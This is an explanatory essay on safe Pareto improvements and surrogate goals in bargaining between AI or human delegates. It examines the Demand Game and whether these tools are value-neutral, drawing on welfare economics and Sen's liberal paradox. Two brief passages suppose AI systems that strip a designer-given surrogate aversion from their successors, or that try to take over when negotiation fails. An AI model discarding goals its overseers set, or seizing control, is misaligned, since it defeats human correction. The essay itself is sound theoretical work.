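# Are safe Pareto improvements and surrogate goals value-neutral?

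## How safe Pareto improvements and surrogate goals work, and what neutrality is claimed for them

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to how agents bargain on behalf of other parties that leaves each of those parties at least as well off as they would have been without it, however the agents would have bargained. The best-known kind is a surrogate goal, an extra goal given to an agent so that threats against the agent target something harmless. Researchers developed both ideas mainly to limit the damage from conflicts between AI systems, but the theory applies equally to human delegates. Supporters say these tools reduce the harm from conflict without anyone having to judge whose preferences are worthier or what bargain would be fair. Assessing that claim takes some game theory, because the assumptions are in the details of how SPIs are constructed.

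### The Demand Game

A game consists of a set of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. Payoffs, also called utilities, are numbers that represent how much a player wants an outcome, and they need not be amounts of money. One action strictly dominates another when it gives the player a higher payoff whatever the other players do. An outcome is a Pareto improvement on another if no player is worse off in it. The usual definition also requires that at least one player be better off; in the SPI literature, that is a strict improvement.

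The party whose payoffs count, called the principal, often has an agent play the game for it. This agent is called the delegate (some papers say "representative"). A principal can be a person, an organisation or an AI system that hands a negotiation to another AI system.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, build their main example, the Demand Game, out of a dispute over oil. Geologists have found it in the desert between Aliceland and Bobbesia, and both countries now want the land. Each can raise an army or not, and each can demand the desert or leave it to the other. Arming strictly dominates staying unarmed, since an armed country can invade an unarmed one, with payoffs of 5 for the invader and −5 for the victim. That leaves four outcomes that could really happen (Aliceland's payoff comes first):

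| | Bobbesia demands, armed | Bobbesia refrains, armed |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands, armed** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland refrains, armed** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The parliaments hand the decision to expert commissions, one led by Alice and the other by Bob, because they trust the commissions' judgement more than their own. The default instruction is to do whatever is best for the country, and neither parliament knows what the commissions will decide. The game has two outcomes in which one side demands, the other yields, and neither would want to switch alone. The two countries disagree about which of these outcomes is better. However clever Alice and Bob are, both may demand, which would lead to war.

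An ordinary treaty is hard to reach here. Suppose someone proposes tossing a coin for the desert, which would be worth 1 to each country on average. If each parliament expects the other side to back down, each expects a payoff of 2 from the default, and both reject the coin toss. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, make the same point about the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. They add a worse problem, which is that players have reason to claim they are confident of winning whatever they privately believe, so it may be impossible to find out what the parties really expect.

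Oesterheld and Conitzer propose leaving the commissions in charge of the bargaining but changing their options and how they score the outcomes. Both parliaments forbid their commissions to raise an army, so each commission can only demand unarmed (by sending just the country's leader) or refrain unarmed. The parliaments also tell the commissions to score the outcome in which both sides demand as if it were war. In the story, the parliaments could do this by paying Alice and Bob according to that score.

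| | Bobbesia demands, unarmed | Bobbesia refrains, unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands, unarmed** | scored −3, −3; truly 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland refrains, unarmed** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The commissions now face the same four pairs of numbers as before, so they should bargain the same way. In the case where they would have gone to war, two unarmed leaders quarrel over a desert instead, and each country's true payoff is 1. The other three outcomes keep their old payoffs.

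The argument fails without the false score. If the parliaments only disarmed and let the commissions work with the true payoffs, demanding would give a higher payoff than refraining whatever the other side did (1 instead of 0, or 2 instead of 1). Both commissions would always demand, and both countries would always get 1. Aliceland would be worse off if Bob's commission would have yielded under the default, because Aliceland would then have got 2, so plain disarmament is not an SPI. The false score avoids this problem because a commission that would have backed down from a war still backs down.

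If both countries play the armed game's only symmetric equilibrium, each demands with probability 1/4, war breaks out one time in sixteen, and the default is worth 0.75 to each country. The new instructions raise that to 1. The case for the new instructions does not depend on these numbers, which makes it attractive to parliaments that do not trust such estimates.

Each parliament makes its instruction conditional on a matching one from the other side, because otherwise either country could profit by sending an army after all. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such conditional instructions can sustain any SPI, so that neither principal gains by withdrawing alone. The proof requires that the default give each principal at least the payoff it could secure against opponents trying to minimize that payoff.

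### The definition and its two assumptions

Write Γ for the original game, Γˢ for the game that the principals tell their delegates to play instead, and Π(Γ) for whatever outcome the delegates would reach in Γ. Then Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement on Γ if

**u**(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ **u**(Π(Γ)) with certainty.

Here **u** lists the principals' true payoffs, not the scores given to the delegates, and the inequality must hold for each principal. The SPI is strict if some principal also has a positive chance of doing strictly better.

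The phrase "with certainty" matters because Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the principals face Knightian uncertainty, meaning they cannot or will not put probabilities on what their delegates would do. A principal in that position can still list the ways the delegates might reason and check whether the new game does at least as well under each one. If it does, the principal can accept the change without determining how the delegates actually reason.

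No guarantee is possible if the delegates might do anything. For example, they might demand in the new game exactly where they would have yielded in the old one. So the proof relies on two assumptions that link how delegates play one game to how they play another.

The first concerns dominated actions: delegates never play them, and striking them out of the game makes no difference to how the delegates play the rest. The second concerns isomorphic games. Two games are isomorphic if their actions match one for one and each player's payoffs agree up to a positive multiple and an added constant. In symbols, there is a matching Φ of actions with

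uᵢ(a) = λᵢ · u′ᵢ(Φ(a)) + cᵢ, where λᵢ > 0,

for every player i and every outcome a. The assumption is that once nobody has a dominated action left, delegates play isomorphic games alike: whatever they would do in one, they do the matching thing in the other.

In the Demand Game, the first assumption implies that the commissions play the full game, with its armed and unarmed options, exactly as they would play its armed part alone. The armed part is isomorphic to the new game, with "demand, armed" matched to "demand, unarmed" and "refrain, armed" matched to "refrain, unarmed"; the multiples are 1 and the constants 0. The second assumption then implies that the commissions reach the matching outcome in the new game. The true payoffs are equal in three of the four cells and rise from −3, −3 to 1, 1 in the fourth, so the new game is an SPI, and it is strict if war had any chance of happening.

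The two assumptions require delegates to play matching games consistently, but they allow foolish or lopsided play. To show that the assumptions are consistent with each other, Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that each delegate owns a book. Every page describes one game without dominated actions and recommends a move, and no two pages describe isomorphic games. A delegate removes the dominated actions from the game at hand, finds the matching page and follows its recommendation. Delegates like these satisfy both assumptions whatever their books recommend. Alice's book could tell her always to demand and Bob's could tell him always to yield, or both could recommend war every time.

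These assumptions can still fail. Oesterheld and Conitzer concede that ignoring dominated actions becomes implausible when delegates can make binding commitments of their own or meet repeatedly. The assumption about isomorphic games has a difficulty that goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. People often coordinate on whatever stands out, and what stands out depends on names and context that a payoff table omits. A commission might well act more boldly when "demand" means sending a politician than when it means sending tanks, even if its pay is the same either way. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that any context that matters to the players should be in the description of the game, and that the assumption would then apply only to games whose contexts also match. That is fair, but it leaves fewer real disputes in which anyone can be sure that two games match.

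Later work has relaxed this setup. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) defines an SPI as any transformation of the players' strategies that leaves every player at least as well off, whatever the original strategies were. Two parties who would otherwise fight over a territory might tell their delegates to accept a lottery in which each party's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025), delegates play a token game, whose moves mean nothing until the principals' commitments translate the result into real actions. In each of these schemes, the parties keep the contest but change the consequences of losing it or failing to settle it.

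### Surrogate goals

Unlike the Demand Game, where both countries must change their instructions, a surrogate goal requires a change only from the side that expects threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026), which also tests the idea on language models, explains it with a small commercial threat. A business owner has handed some decisions to an AI agent. A competitor (the threatener) tells the agent that it will spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business (the target) unless the business leaves the local market. If the agent gives in, the owner loses the market. If it refuses and the competitor carries out the threat, both sides are worse off, because the competitor has spent $100 and the business's reputation is damaged.

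Now the owner gives the agent an additional goal, which is to care about the competitor burning $100 exactly as much as about the competitor spending $100 on hostile advertising. The competitor can threaten to burn the money instead. Carrying out this threat costs the competitor the same amount, and the agent is just as likely to give in, so the competitor loses nothing by switching threats. If the agent gives in, the owner loses the market as before. If the agent refuses and the competitor carries out the threat, the competitor burns $100 and the owner's reputation is unharmed.

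If the agent cares exactly as much about the surrogate goal as about its original goal, the threatener has no reason to prefer the harmless threat to the harmful one. One remedy, which Oesterheld and colleagues mention, is to make the agent slightly less likely to give in to ordinary threats. Another, which DiGiovanni describes in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, is to have the agent care slightly more about the surrogate. Suppose carrying out a surrogate threat would leave the threatener worse off by x, and carrying out an ordinary threat would leave it worse off by x plus a tiny amount ε. If the agent is equally likely to concede to either, the threatener does better by switching to the surrogate threat. DiGiovanni calls the result an approximate SPI, because this small advantage could tempt the threatener to demand very slightly more.

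A surrogate goal works only if the threatener believes that the agent really cares about burned money. Otherwise, the threatener will go back to making threats that would do real harm. Even when it works, a surrogate goal only removes the harm of an executed threat. Extortion still benefits the threatener, whose chance of getting the market is unchanged.

Oesterheld and Conitzer call an SPI unilateral if only one principal has to change their delegate's instructions. In their example, two robots share a resource. Robot 1 always does better by trying to steal it, so Robot 2 guards it closely, which slows both of them down. Each robot must also choose between two projects, and their owners disagree about which is better. Robot 1's owner can forbid stealing and tell the robot to score each outcome as if it had stolen under guard. Robot 2 then has no reason to guard the resource and opens access,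 which improves every outcome for both owners. For example, payoffs of 2, 4 become 3, 5, and payoffs of 4, 2 become 5, 3. The dispute about the projects continues as before. An owner with the power to commit could instead bind Robot 1 to the project that the owner prefers. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that others may be committed, by a sense of fairness or concern for their reputation, to resisting that kind of pressure, but have no reason to resist a change that leaves them better off.

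Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, while working at the Center on Long-Term Risk, according to that research group's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann coined the name in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017). In his version, an agent that fears death threats comes to care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across, in the hope that extortionists will threaten to build one instead. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer then gave the idea a general mathematical form, which they called safe Pareto improvements, in a paper that appeared in short form at a conference in 2021 and in full in a journal in 2022. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky independently had a similar idea, which he described in *Separation from hyperexistential risk* on the reference site Arbital. He considered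 giving an AI system an intense aversion to a piece of paper with a certain meaningless string written on it, so that extortionists would threaten to make the paper, and a system whose goals were reversed by a stray error would try to make it too. Yudkowsky thought the simple version would fail because the system would notice that only its own aversion gave anyone a reason to threaten it with the paper, and would leave the aversion out of its successors.

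### What proponents claim

The fullest statement of the case is DiGiovanni's agenda, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in 2026. In its summary, DiGiovanni claims that safe Pareto improvements can make conflict less damaging without changing each side's bargaining power, and that the agents don't need to agree on what a "fair" deal would be. DiGiovanni qualifies both claims.

An SPI does not require the parties to agree on a fair way to divide the thing in dispute. Aliceland and Bobbesia can remove the war outcome from their table while disagreeing completely about who ought to have the desert. The classic solutions of bargaining theory, by contrast, are formulas that pick one division. The Nash solution, for example, picks the division that maximises the product of the parties' gains over having no deal. Parties can benefit from such a formula only if they settle on the same one,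 and DiGiovanni doubts that even very advanced AI systems would. There is an exception to the SPI's advantage, which DiGiovanni points to in a footnote. When several SPIs are available and the parties rank them differently, they have to settle on one, and the bargaining problem can return in that choice (the literature calls this the SPI selection problem).

The neutrality claim about bargaining power covers surrogate goals and simulated conflict, in which agents who fail to agree honour the result of a simulated war. DiGiovanni writes that these examples "at least" preserve bargaining power, meaning that each party makes the same demands as it would have made originally. In one illustration, two AI systems negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a half share no matter what. The other demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if it does not get it. After the SPI,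 both make the same incompatible demands, but if they fail to agree, each tries to take over without any doomsday device. This matters to DiGiovanni because an intervention that raised demands would make conflict more likely, and one that lowered them would leave somebody open to exploitation.

However, DiGiovanni defines preserving demands as a property that some SPIs have, separate from the definition of an SPI. The claim is also qualified by "all else equal", which sets aside the effects of parties anticipating an SPI. For example, a parliament that knows the next war will be bloodless may appoint a more belligerent commission, which would shift bargaining power before the commissions meet.

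Others make similar but narrower claims. Oesterheld and colleagues write that surrogate goals, unlike a commitment never to give in to threats, do not harm the threatener. They add that nobody has to assess whether the threatener likely will or should make a threat. Paying a competitor a fixed sum to go away would require that assessment, because the sum has to match what the competitor could otherwise expect to extract. Sauerberg and Oesterheld stress that both players should prefer the new game whatever they believe would have happened by default, because each of its outcomes is better than its counterpart in the old game.

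The term "value-neutral" appears nowhere in DiGiovanni's agenda, in Baumann's post or in the main text of the 2021 paper. The closest concept is Baumann's "threatener-neutrality". A surrogate goal has this property if it makes threatening the target neither more nor less attractive than before. This is easy to get wrong. Death threats are illegal but threats to create platinum spheres are not, so replacing one with the other could make extortion less risky for the threatener. Baumann recommends neutrality here on grounds of prudence, without arguing that threateners deserve even-handed treatment. A change that hurts threateners may provoke them to punish it, which would harm the original goal, while a change that helps them gives resources to extortionists.

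### Four meanings of neutrality

"Value-neutral" is thus an outsider's summary, and it runs together at least four different things.

A procedure can be neutral between the parties' preferences, meaning that it takes what each principal wants as given, without vetting it or weighing it against what another principal wants. As written, the definition of an SPI is neutral in this sense. Its inequality must hold for each principal separately, so one principal's gain can't make up for another's loss. The definition also treats a country that wants the desert in order to poison it the same as one that wants the oil.

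Neutrality on fairness means implying nothing about how the parties ought to divide what they are fighting over. If Alice's commission would have won the desert, it still wins it under the SPI, which implies nothing about whether Aliceland had a right to it. An arbitrator who splits every prize in half favors neither party's preferences but is not neutral on fairness.

Neutrality on bargaining power means that nobody's leverage changes. The arbitrator fails this test as well, since the stronger side would otherwise have got more than half. So do the owner who binds Robot 1 to a favourite project and the target who swears never to yield. An SPI can fail it too. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine an extra option in the Demand Game under which a clash of demands ends with Aliceland peacefully annexing the desert. Both countries are still better off than in a war, so the guarantee holds, but Aliceland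 now gets the desert whenever demands clash.

Keeping leverage fixed also leaves the extortionist's prospects unchanged, which some people will not consider neutral. Someone who thinks threats are wrong may agree that adopting a surrogate goal implies no view on fairness and still object that it lets coercion determine the outcome.

In the strongest sense, neutrality means freedom from any value judgement. None of these authors claims it, and it would be hard to defend, because "improvement" is already an evaluative word. The value judgement is explicit in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025), which defines a *safe improvement* relative to any ordering of outcomes the chooser likes, even one that leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. One game is a safe improvement on another if its outcome ranks at least as high under every way of playing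 that fits the assumptions. The chooser might want to favour one of the players or make a profit. The Pareto ordering, which ranks one outcome above another only if nobody loses, is one option, and the result counts as a safe *Pareto* improvement only under that ordering. The reasoning about isomorphic games and dominated actions is the same for every ordering.

The two assumptions about delegates are predictions. If they are false, the guarantee fails, but accepting them doesn't mean approving of anything, and the example of the delegates with their books shows how little they imply about good or fair conduct. The objection that the game-theoretic assumptions are disguised value judgments, and that a proof based on them only returns what was put into them, is therefore weak against these two.

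The thought is more convincing when applied one step earlier, to how the game is set up. Suppose a commission refuses to raise an army because its members think armies are wrong. By the payoffs in the table, it plays a dominated action, so the first assumption is false of it. A game theorist will answer that the payoffs should have included the commission's scruple. That may be right, but someone must then decide which scruples to include, and whether the payoffs should reflect what the commission cares about or what the parliament cares about. Similar judgments are needed to choose the Pareto ordering, the default and the list of players. DiGiovanni reports that Oesterheld himself has found a gap in the justification for the choice of default. As for the list of players, the people who live in Oesterheld and Conitzer's "sparsely populated" desert have no payoffs in the table.

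## Comparing outcomes by the Pareto standard

To check an SPI, a principal uses its own preferences to compare each outcome the delegates might have reached by default with the outcome that would replace it. The table lists the four such pairs in the Demand Game, with Aliceland's payoff first. The last column shows a variant in which Bobbesia has harsher preferences.

| What the commissions would have done | Default | Under the SPI | Under the SPI, if Bobbesia wants defiance punished |
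|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | 1, −4 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

With the original preferences, three of the pairs are ties, so the case for the SPI depends on both countries preferring an unarmed clash to a war. Each parliament can judge for itself whether it has that preference. Nobody has to decide whether peace is worth more to Aliceland than to Bobbesia, or compare outcomes from different rows, such as Aliceland getting the desert and Bobbesia getting it. The two countries would never agree on which of those is better.

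Even the ties depend on what the countries care about. A parliament that was proud of its army would rate each unarmed outcome slightly below its armed counterpart, and the SPI would then fail the Pareto standard in the three tied rows.

### Hostile preferences

In the last column, Bobbesia's parliament believes that anyone who defies its claim ought to suffer for it, so it rates a clash between two unarmed leaders at −4, one point worse than war. The armed game and the commissions' scores are unchanged, so the commissions should bargain as they did before. But when both demand, Bobbesia gets −4 under the new instructions instead of the −3 it would get from war, so the instructions are no longer an SPI. Aliceland's gain of 4 cannot make up for that loss, which means the more vindictive country can in effect block the change.

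The two countries might still find a different SPI. For example, they could agree that Bobbesia gets the desert whenever demands clash. Aliceland would then get 0 and Bobbesia 2, which both should prefer to war. But Aliceland would do worse because Bobbesia is vindictive, since it would have got 1 from a clash with a milder neighbour.

Hostility also comes in degrees. Suppose each country's payoff is its old payoff minus *k* times the other country's old payoff, so that *k* measures spite. War is then worth −3 + 3*k* to each country and the unarmed clash is worth 1 − *k*, so replacing war with the clash gains each of them

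(1 − *k*) − (−3 + 3*k*) = 4(1 − *k*).

Without spite, the gain is 4. At *k* = 0.8, demanding is now the better move whatever the other country does. It yields −0.6 instead of −1.6 if the other country demands, and 2 instead of 0.2 if it refrains. War is therefore certain by default, but disarmament still raises each country's payoff from −0.6 to 0.2. At *k* = 1, the gain disappears.

At that point each country's payoff is the other's with the sign reversed, which makes the game constant-sum (the payoffs add up to the same total at every outcome). In a two-player constant-sum game, whatever one side gains the other loses, so no strict SPI can exist. Oesterheld and Conitzer give a more general condition. Even if the principals can replace any outcome with any feasible outcome or lottery over outcomes, they can find a strict SPI only if the delegates might reach an outcome that is not Pareto-optimal,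 meaning one where some principal could be made better off without making another worse off.

The guarantee therefore treats all preferences alike, but the chance of finding an SPI depends on what the parties want. Rivals who mostly want something for themselves have a good chance, while rivals who mostly want to hurt each other have little or none. This limits the sense in which SPIs can be called "neutral between preferences", though it is hardly a flaw in the design, because no method that requires everyone's consent could do better for hostile rivals.

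This problem could well come up in practice. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published DiGiovanni's agenda, also studies how malicious traits such as spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness emerge in language models. Retributive feelings are also common among people. Oesterheld and Conitzer expect these feelings to make people resist coercion but not SPIs, yet someone with strong retributive feelings might also be unable to accept a conflict ending without punishment.

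An analyst could avoid the difficulty by leaving hostile preferences out of the payoffs. Welfare economists often do something similar. As Hands (2013) explains in *Mark Blaug on the normativity of welfare economics*, the usual formula for social welfare assumes that nobody's utility reflects envy or altruism. If the analyst removed the hostile preferences from Bobbesia's payoffs, the SPI would meet the Pareto standard. But Bobbesia's parliament would still be worse off by its own standards and would have good reason to refuse. The analyst would also have judged whose preferences are worthy, which SPIs are meant to make unnecessary.

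### Replacing the Pareto ordering

Oesterheld and Conitzer's 2025 paper allows safe improvements to use any ranking of outcomes, which shows how much of the theory depends on the Pareto ordering. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob will play one of three versions of Chicken, and someone else has to choose which. The second version removes a dominated move from the first, so Alice and Bob should play the two in the same way. The third is isomorphic to the second, with every payoff *x* turned into 2*x* + 4. Matching the outcomes one by one shows that both players always do better in the third version than in the first. A friend of both would therefore choose the third, without having to guess who will swerve.

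Someone with other aims can use the same reasoning. The correspondences between outcomes hold in both directions, so if war in the armed Demand Game matches the clash in the disarmed one, the clash also matches war. An arms dealer who ranks outcomes by the number of weapons sold prefers every armed outcome to its disarmed counterpart. The same proof, run backwards, then shows that the armed game is a safe improvement on the disarmed one for the dealer. An adviser who cared only about Aliceland could get a safe improvement by giving it the desert in all four cases, since no default outcome is worth more than 2 to Aliceland.

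The preference for peace and mutual benefit therefore comes from the Pareto ordering and the decision to apply it to the principals' payoffs, not from the reasoning about dominated actions and isomorphic games. The commissions' own scores are the same for an unarmed clash as for war, so by those scores the new instructions improve nothing.

### Is the Pareto criterion a value judgement?

Someone might accept that the ordering is a choice and still think it is free of values. Economists argued about this for decades. In the 1930s many stopped adding up people's utilities because they doubted that science could compare one person's satisfaction with another's. The "new welfare economics" that followed relied on Pareto's idea of efficiency. Its founders, among them Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson, openly brought in ethics when they had to choose between efficient allocations that favoured different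 people. But many economists, like Pareto, thought efficiency itself was a purely technical matter.

The historian of economics Mark Blaug disagreed. In a passage that Hands quotes, Blaug lists three assumptions behind Pareto optimality: that individuals are the best judges of their own welfare, that only individuals' welfare counts towards social welfare, and that nobody may compare the welfare of different individuals. Blaug considered all three value judgements. Hands agrees about the first two, if "optimal" is supposed to mean "desirable", but thinks the ban on comparisons expresses a view about the limits of measurement, not an ethical one. Ian Little had argued in *A Critique of Welfare Economics* (1950) that people use words such as "welfare" to recommend things as well as to describe them. Amartya Sen argued in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that welfare economics aims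 at recommendations, and that a recommendation is a value judgement even if nobody disputes it.

Chris Archibald (1959) and Pieter Hennipman (1992) took the other side. Archibald saw welfare economics as a study of how different arrangements affect people's ability to get what they choose. An economist can carry out that study without approving of the choices, and its results are not recommendations. Hennipman added that any advice based on it applies only if you want efficiency. He also thought it unwise to treat efficiency as good in itself, since one might well prefer an inefficient Gestapo to an efficient one. According to Hands, Blaug and Hennipman often talked past each other, partly because Blaug used "normative" for rules of scientific method as well as for ethics.

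For SPIs, most of the disagreement goes away once we separate two claims. The claim that both parliaments prefer an unarmed clash to a war is factual, and even an enemy of both countries could accept it. It doesn't follow that the commissions should go unarmed unless we add a further premise. A proof that something is an SPI establishes only factual claims, as Archibald and Hennipman would have said. Recommending SPIs requires the further premise, and Blaug was right that this premise is a value judgement.

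A parliament deciding for itself needs only a weak version of the premise, because it already prefers the result. An outsider deciding whether to arrange an SPI for others has to think that giving these parties what they prefer is good, or at least not bad. For example, two rival gangs might find an SPI that lets them contest a city's protection money without shooting each other. Both would prefer it to a gang war, but that alone doesn't show that anybody should help them set it up.

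Blaug's list also needs some adjustment for SPIs. The definition of an SPI requires only that we judge outcomes for a parliament by its own ranking, not that we assume the parliament is the best judge of its own welfare. Hands draws a similar distinction between saying that consumers are free to choose and saying that their choices are always in their interest. The definition also doesn't use comparisons between people, though it doesn't forbid them or imply that they are meaningless.

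*Equity and the Pareto Principle*, an essay that began as a lecture in 2000, tests how much moral weight the further premise can bear. It starts from the claim that one ought to do something if and only if it would make someone better off and nobody worse off. The "only if" half fails because a university ought to hire the best candidate for a job even though the other candidates lose by it. The "if" half also fails if being better off just means getting what one wants, since people want trivial and malign things, and some have an urge to drink a can of paint (an example borrowed from the philosopher Donald Davidson). The essay therefore takes "better off" to mean having a life that really goes better. On that reading, one arguably ought to bring about a Pareto improvement unless other obligations outweigh it or a better option is available.

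SPIs are on the weaker side of that argument. The payoffs in a game represent whatever a principal wants, so raising every payoff does not by itself show that anyone's life goes better. There are usually other reasons to be glad when a war doesn't happen, but they depend on what wars do to people and would apply even if one of the parliaments wanted the war.

Some philosophers defend the Pareto standard on more political grounds. Joseph Heath, as Endörfer and Larue (2024) describe his view in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, holds that appeals to efficiency are less controversial than appeals to equality because changes that benefit everyone need not provoke opposition. They reply with an example in which blue apples come into fashion and the price of red ones collapses. Ann, who grows red apples and has no savings, starves, while Bob, who grows blue ones, prospers. Both the old and new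 distributions are Pareto-efficient, so efficiency gives no reason to object to what happened to Ann.

The apple story doesn't directly count against SPIs. The shift made Ann worse off, so it was not a Pareto improvement, and an SPI she was party to could not have done this. Heath's point about opposition also fits SPIs fairly well, as long as nobody has punitive preferences. But the story does show why efficiency shouldn't be taken as a sign that the outcome is good for everyone, since an SPI can remove every wasteful outcome from a conflict and still leave one side with nothing.

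### Sen's liberal paradox

If preferences count regardless of their content, then preferences about other people's private lives count too. Sen showed in 1970 that the Pareto principle then conflicts with even a small amount of personal liberty. His example involves a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two men, whom commentators usually call Prude and Lewd. Prude would prefer that nobody read the book, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd wants somebody to read it, preferably Prude, because that would amuse him most.

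If each man's preference decides whether he reads the book, then nobody reading it ranks above Prude reading it, because Prude would rather not. Lewd reading it ranks above nobody reading it, because Lewd would like to. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so the Pareto principle ranks the first above the second. Every option therefore ranks below another. Sen proved that no rule for ranking social outcomes can respect both the Pareto principle and this minimal liberty for every possible set of preferences.

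A small change to the story produces an SPI. Suppose each man has his own copy of the book and a delegate who acts for him. Whatever the other does, Prude prefers not to read and Lewd prefers to read, so by default only Lewd reads. Both men would rather that only Prude read, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both would be better off if both cooperated. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove, using only the assumption about dominated actions, that instructing both delegates to cooperate is a strict SPI in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Here, cooperating means that Prude reads a book he hates and Lewd gives up a book he likes.

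Many liberals would say that the default was fine and that the "improvement" satisfies two people's wish to interfere with each other. The usual defence is that both men waived their rights by agreeing to it, so nobody has violated those rights. Sen was not satisfied with this, because somebody would then have to police private reading to make sure Prude kept his side of the bargain. A committed delegate might make the policing easier, but that would do little to reassure a liberal. The liberal objection applies when an improvement consists mainly in satisfying someone's wishes about how somebody else lives. It doesn't apply to the Demand Game, because war damages both countries in ways that are plainly their own concern.

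### Certainty and expected gains

The Pareto ordering compares outcomes, but the principals don't know which outcome their delegates would reach. An SPI has to do at least as well in every case, which is a stricter test than comparing expected payoffs, where each outcome is weighted by its probability. Oesterheld and Conitzer call the stricter comparison dominance, and consider it the only widely accepted one for someone who has no probabilities. In their 2025 paper, they say that probabilities might be lacking when a game has several stable outcomes, because predicting which one the players will reach is "an unsolved and probably unsolvable problem".

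The stricter test has a price, which they illustrate with this game:

| | Player 2: *a* | Player 2: *b* | Player 2: *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: *a*** | −5, −5 | 4, 0 | 10, −100 |
| **Player 1: *b*** | 0, 4 | 1, 1 | 10, −100 |
| **Player 1: *c*** | −100, 10 | −100, 10 | 3, 3 |

Both players always do better with *a* or *b* than with *c*, so delegates never play *c*, which leaves a version of Chicken. Suppose the delegates settle on payoffs of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability. Each player's expected payoff is then ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2. If the players could bind both delegates to *c*, each player would get 3 for certain.

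No SPI can achieve that. When Player 1 would have got 4, an SPI must still give Player 1 at least 4 and Player 2 at least 0. The outcome (4, 0) is Pareto-optimal, so it has to stay as it is. The same is true of (0, 4), so each player's expected payoff remains 2.

The shortfall is smaller when the default is more wasteful. If (4, 0) and (0, 4) each have a probability of 0.4 and the disaster at (−5, −5) has a probability of 0.2, each player's expected payoff is 0.6. An SPI that turns the disaster into (3, 3) raises this to 2.2, which is most of the way to 3.

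Giving up the rest may express a value or an attitude to uncertainty, depending on whether the players are unable or unwilling to form probabilities. Players who have no idea how their delegates will play don't know that a sure 3 beats what they have, so they aren't knowingly giving anything up. If the players know that the odds are even, they can agree on *c*, and the theory allows this.

But suppose a designer is choosing for both players, has good evidence that the odds are even, and still insists on an SPI. Both players would have accepted the sure 3. The designer refuses it because whichever player would have come out ahead would get 3 instead of 4. This policy puts ensuring that nobody ends up worse off above raising everyone's expected payoff. Since the designer has good evidence about the odds, the policy can be defended only as a view about what people are owed, not as a response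 to missing information.

Like uncertainty, the Pareto standard is an obstacle to reaching 3, 3. If the two payoffs are on a common scale, we can rank outcomes by their sum. The four outcomes that the delegates might reach total −10, 4, 4 and 2, while 3, 3 totals 6. By that ordering, binding both delegates to *c* is a safe improvement whatever they would have done, so no probabilities are needed. To reach 3, 3, it is enough to drop either the demand for certainty or the refusal to weigh Player 2's gain of 3 against Player 1's loss of 1, so caution about uncertainty is only partly responsible for the lost gain.

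Certainty also depends on what the principals think possible. In DiGiovanni's general definition, the guarantee covers only a specified set of original strategies. If the players could rule out (4, 0) and (0, 4) in advance, a sure (3, 3) would qualify as an SPI. If they add more possibilities to the set, fewer changes will qualify. What belongs in the set is mostly a question of fact, though a more cautious person may include possibilities that others would dismiss.

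The strict test forgoes some gains, but it avoids a well-known problem with expected payoffs. Suppose each player in the game above is 80 per cent sure of being the one who gets 4. Each expects 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 from leaving matters to the delegates, so both turn down the settlement that would give them a sure 3. By their own estimates, leaving matters to the delegates is a Pareto improvement on the settlement. But their probabilities of winning add up to 160 per cent, so at least one of them is wrong, and no shared estimate would make both better off than the settlement does.

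The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin used the term "spurious unanimity" for this sort of agreement, in which people rank two options the same way only because their disagreement about the facts offsets their disagreement about what they want. Mongin doubted that such agreement deserves the respect unanimity usually gets. One reason for doubt is that the players would stop agreeing if they shared their information and settled on the same probabilities.

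Whether parties agree to adopt an SPI does not depend on how likely they think each outcome is. Both parliaments can accept the new instructions even if each is sure that the other side will back down. But they must both expect the commissions to bargain the same way without armies as with them. If each parliament privately expected the other side's commission to give in more easily once the armies were gone, both might still sign, but they would again be betting against each other.

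## How payoffs are represented and when their scale matters

The payoffs in a game represent how much each party wants each outcome, but they have no unit. If Aliceland gains 4 from an SPI and Bobbesia gains 40, the difference may only reflect the scale someone chose when writing down Bobbesia's preferences. The original kind of SPI works whatever units the parties use, but some newer kinds need a common scale.

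### What the numbers mean

The usual way to assign payoffs, developed by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s, measures how much someone wants an outcome by the risks they would take to get it. In the Demand Game, Bobbesia's best realistic outcome is winning the desert, and its worst is war. Any two numbers will do for these outcomes, as long as winning gets the higher one. The game uses 2 and −3. Suppose Bobbesia's parliament finds an 80 per cent chance of winning, with war otherwise, exactly as good as both sides refraining. Then both refraining is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−3) = 1. If a 60 per cent chance of winning is as good as yielding, then yielding is worth 0.

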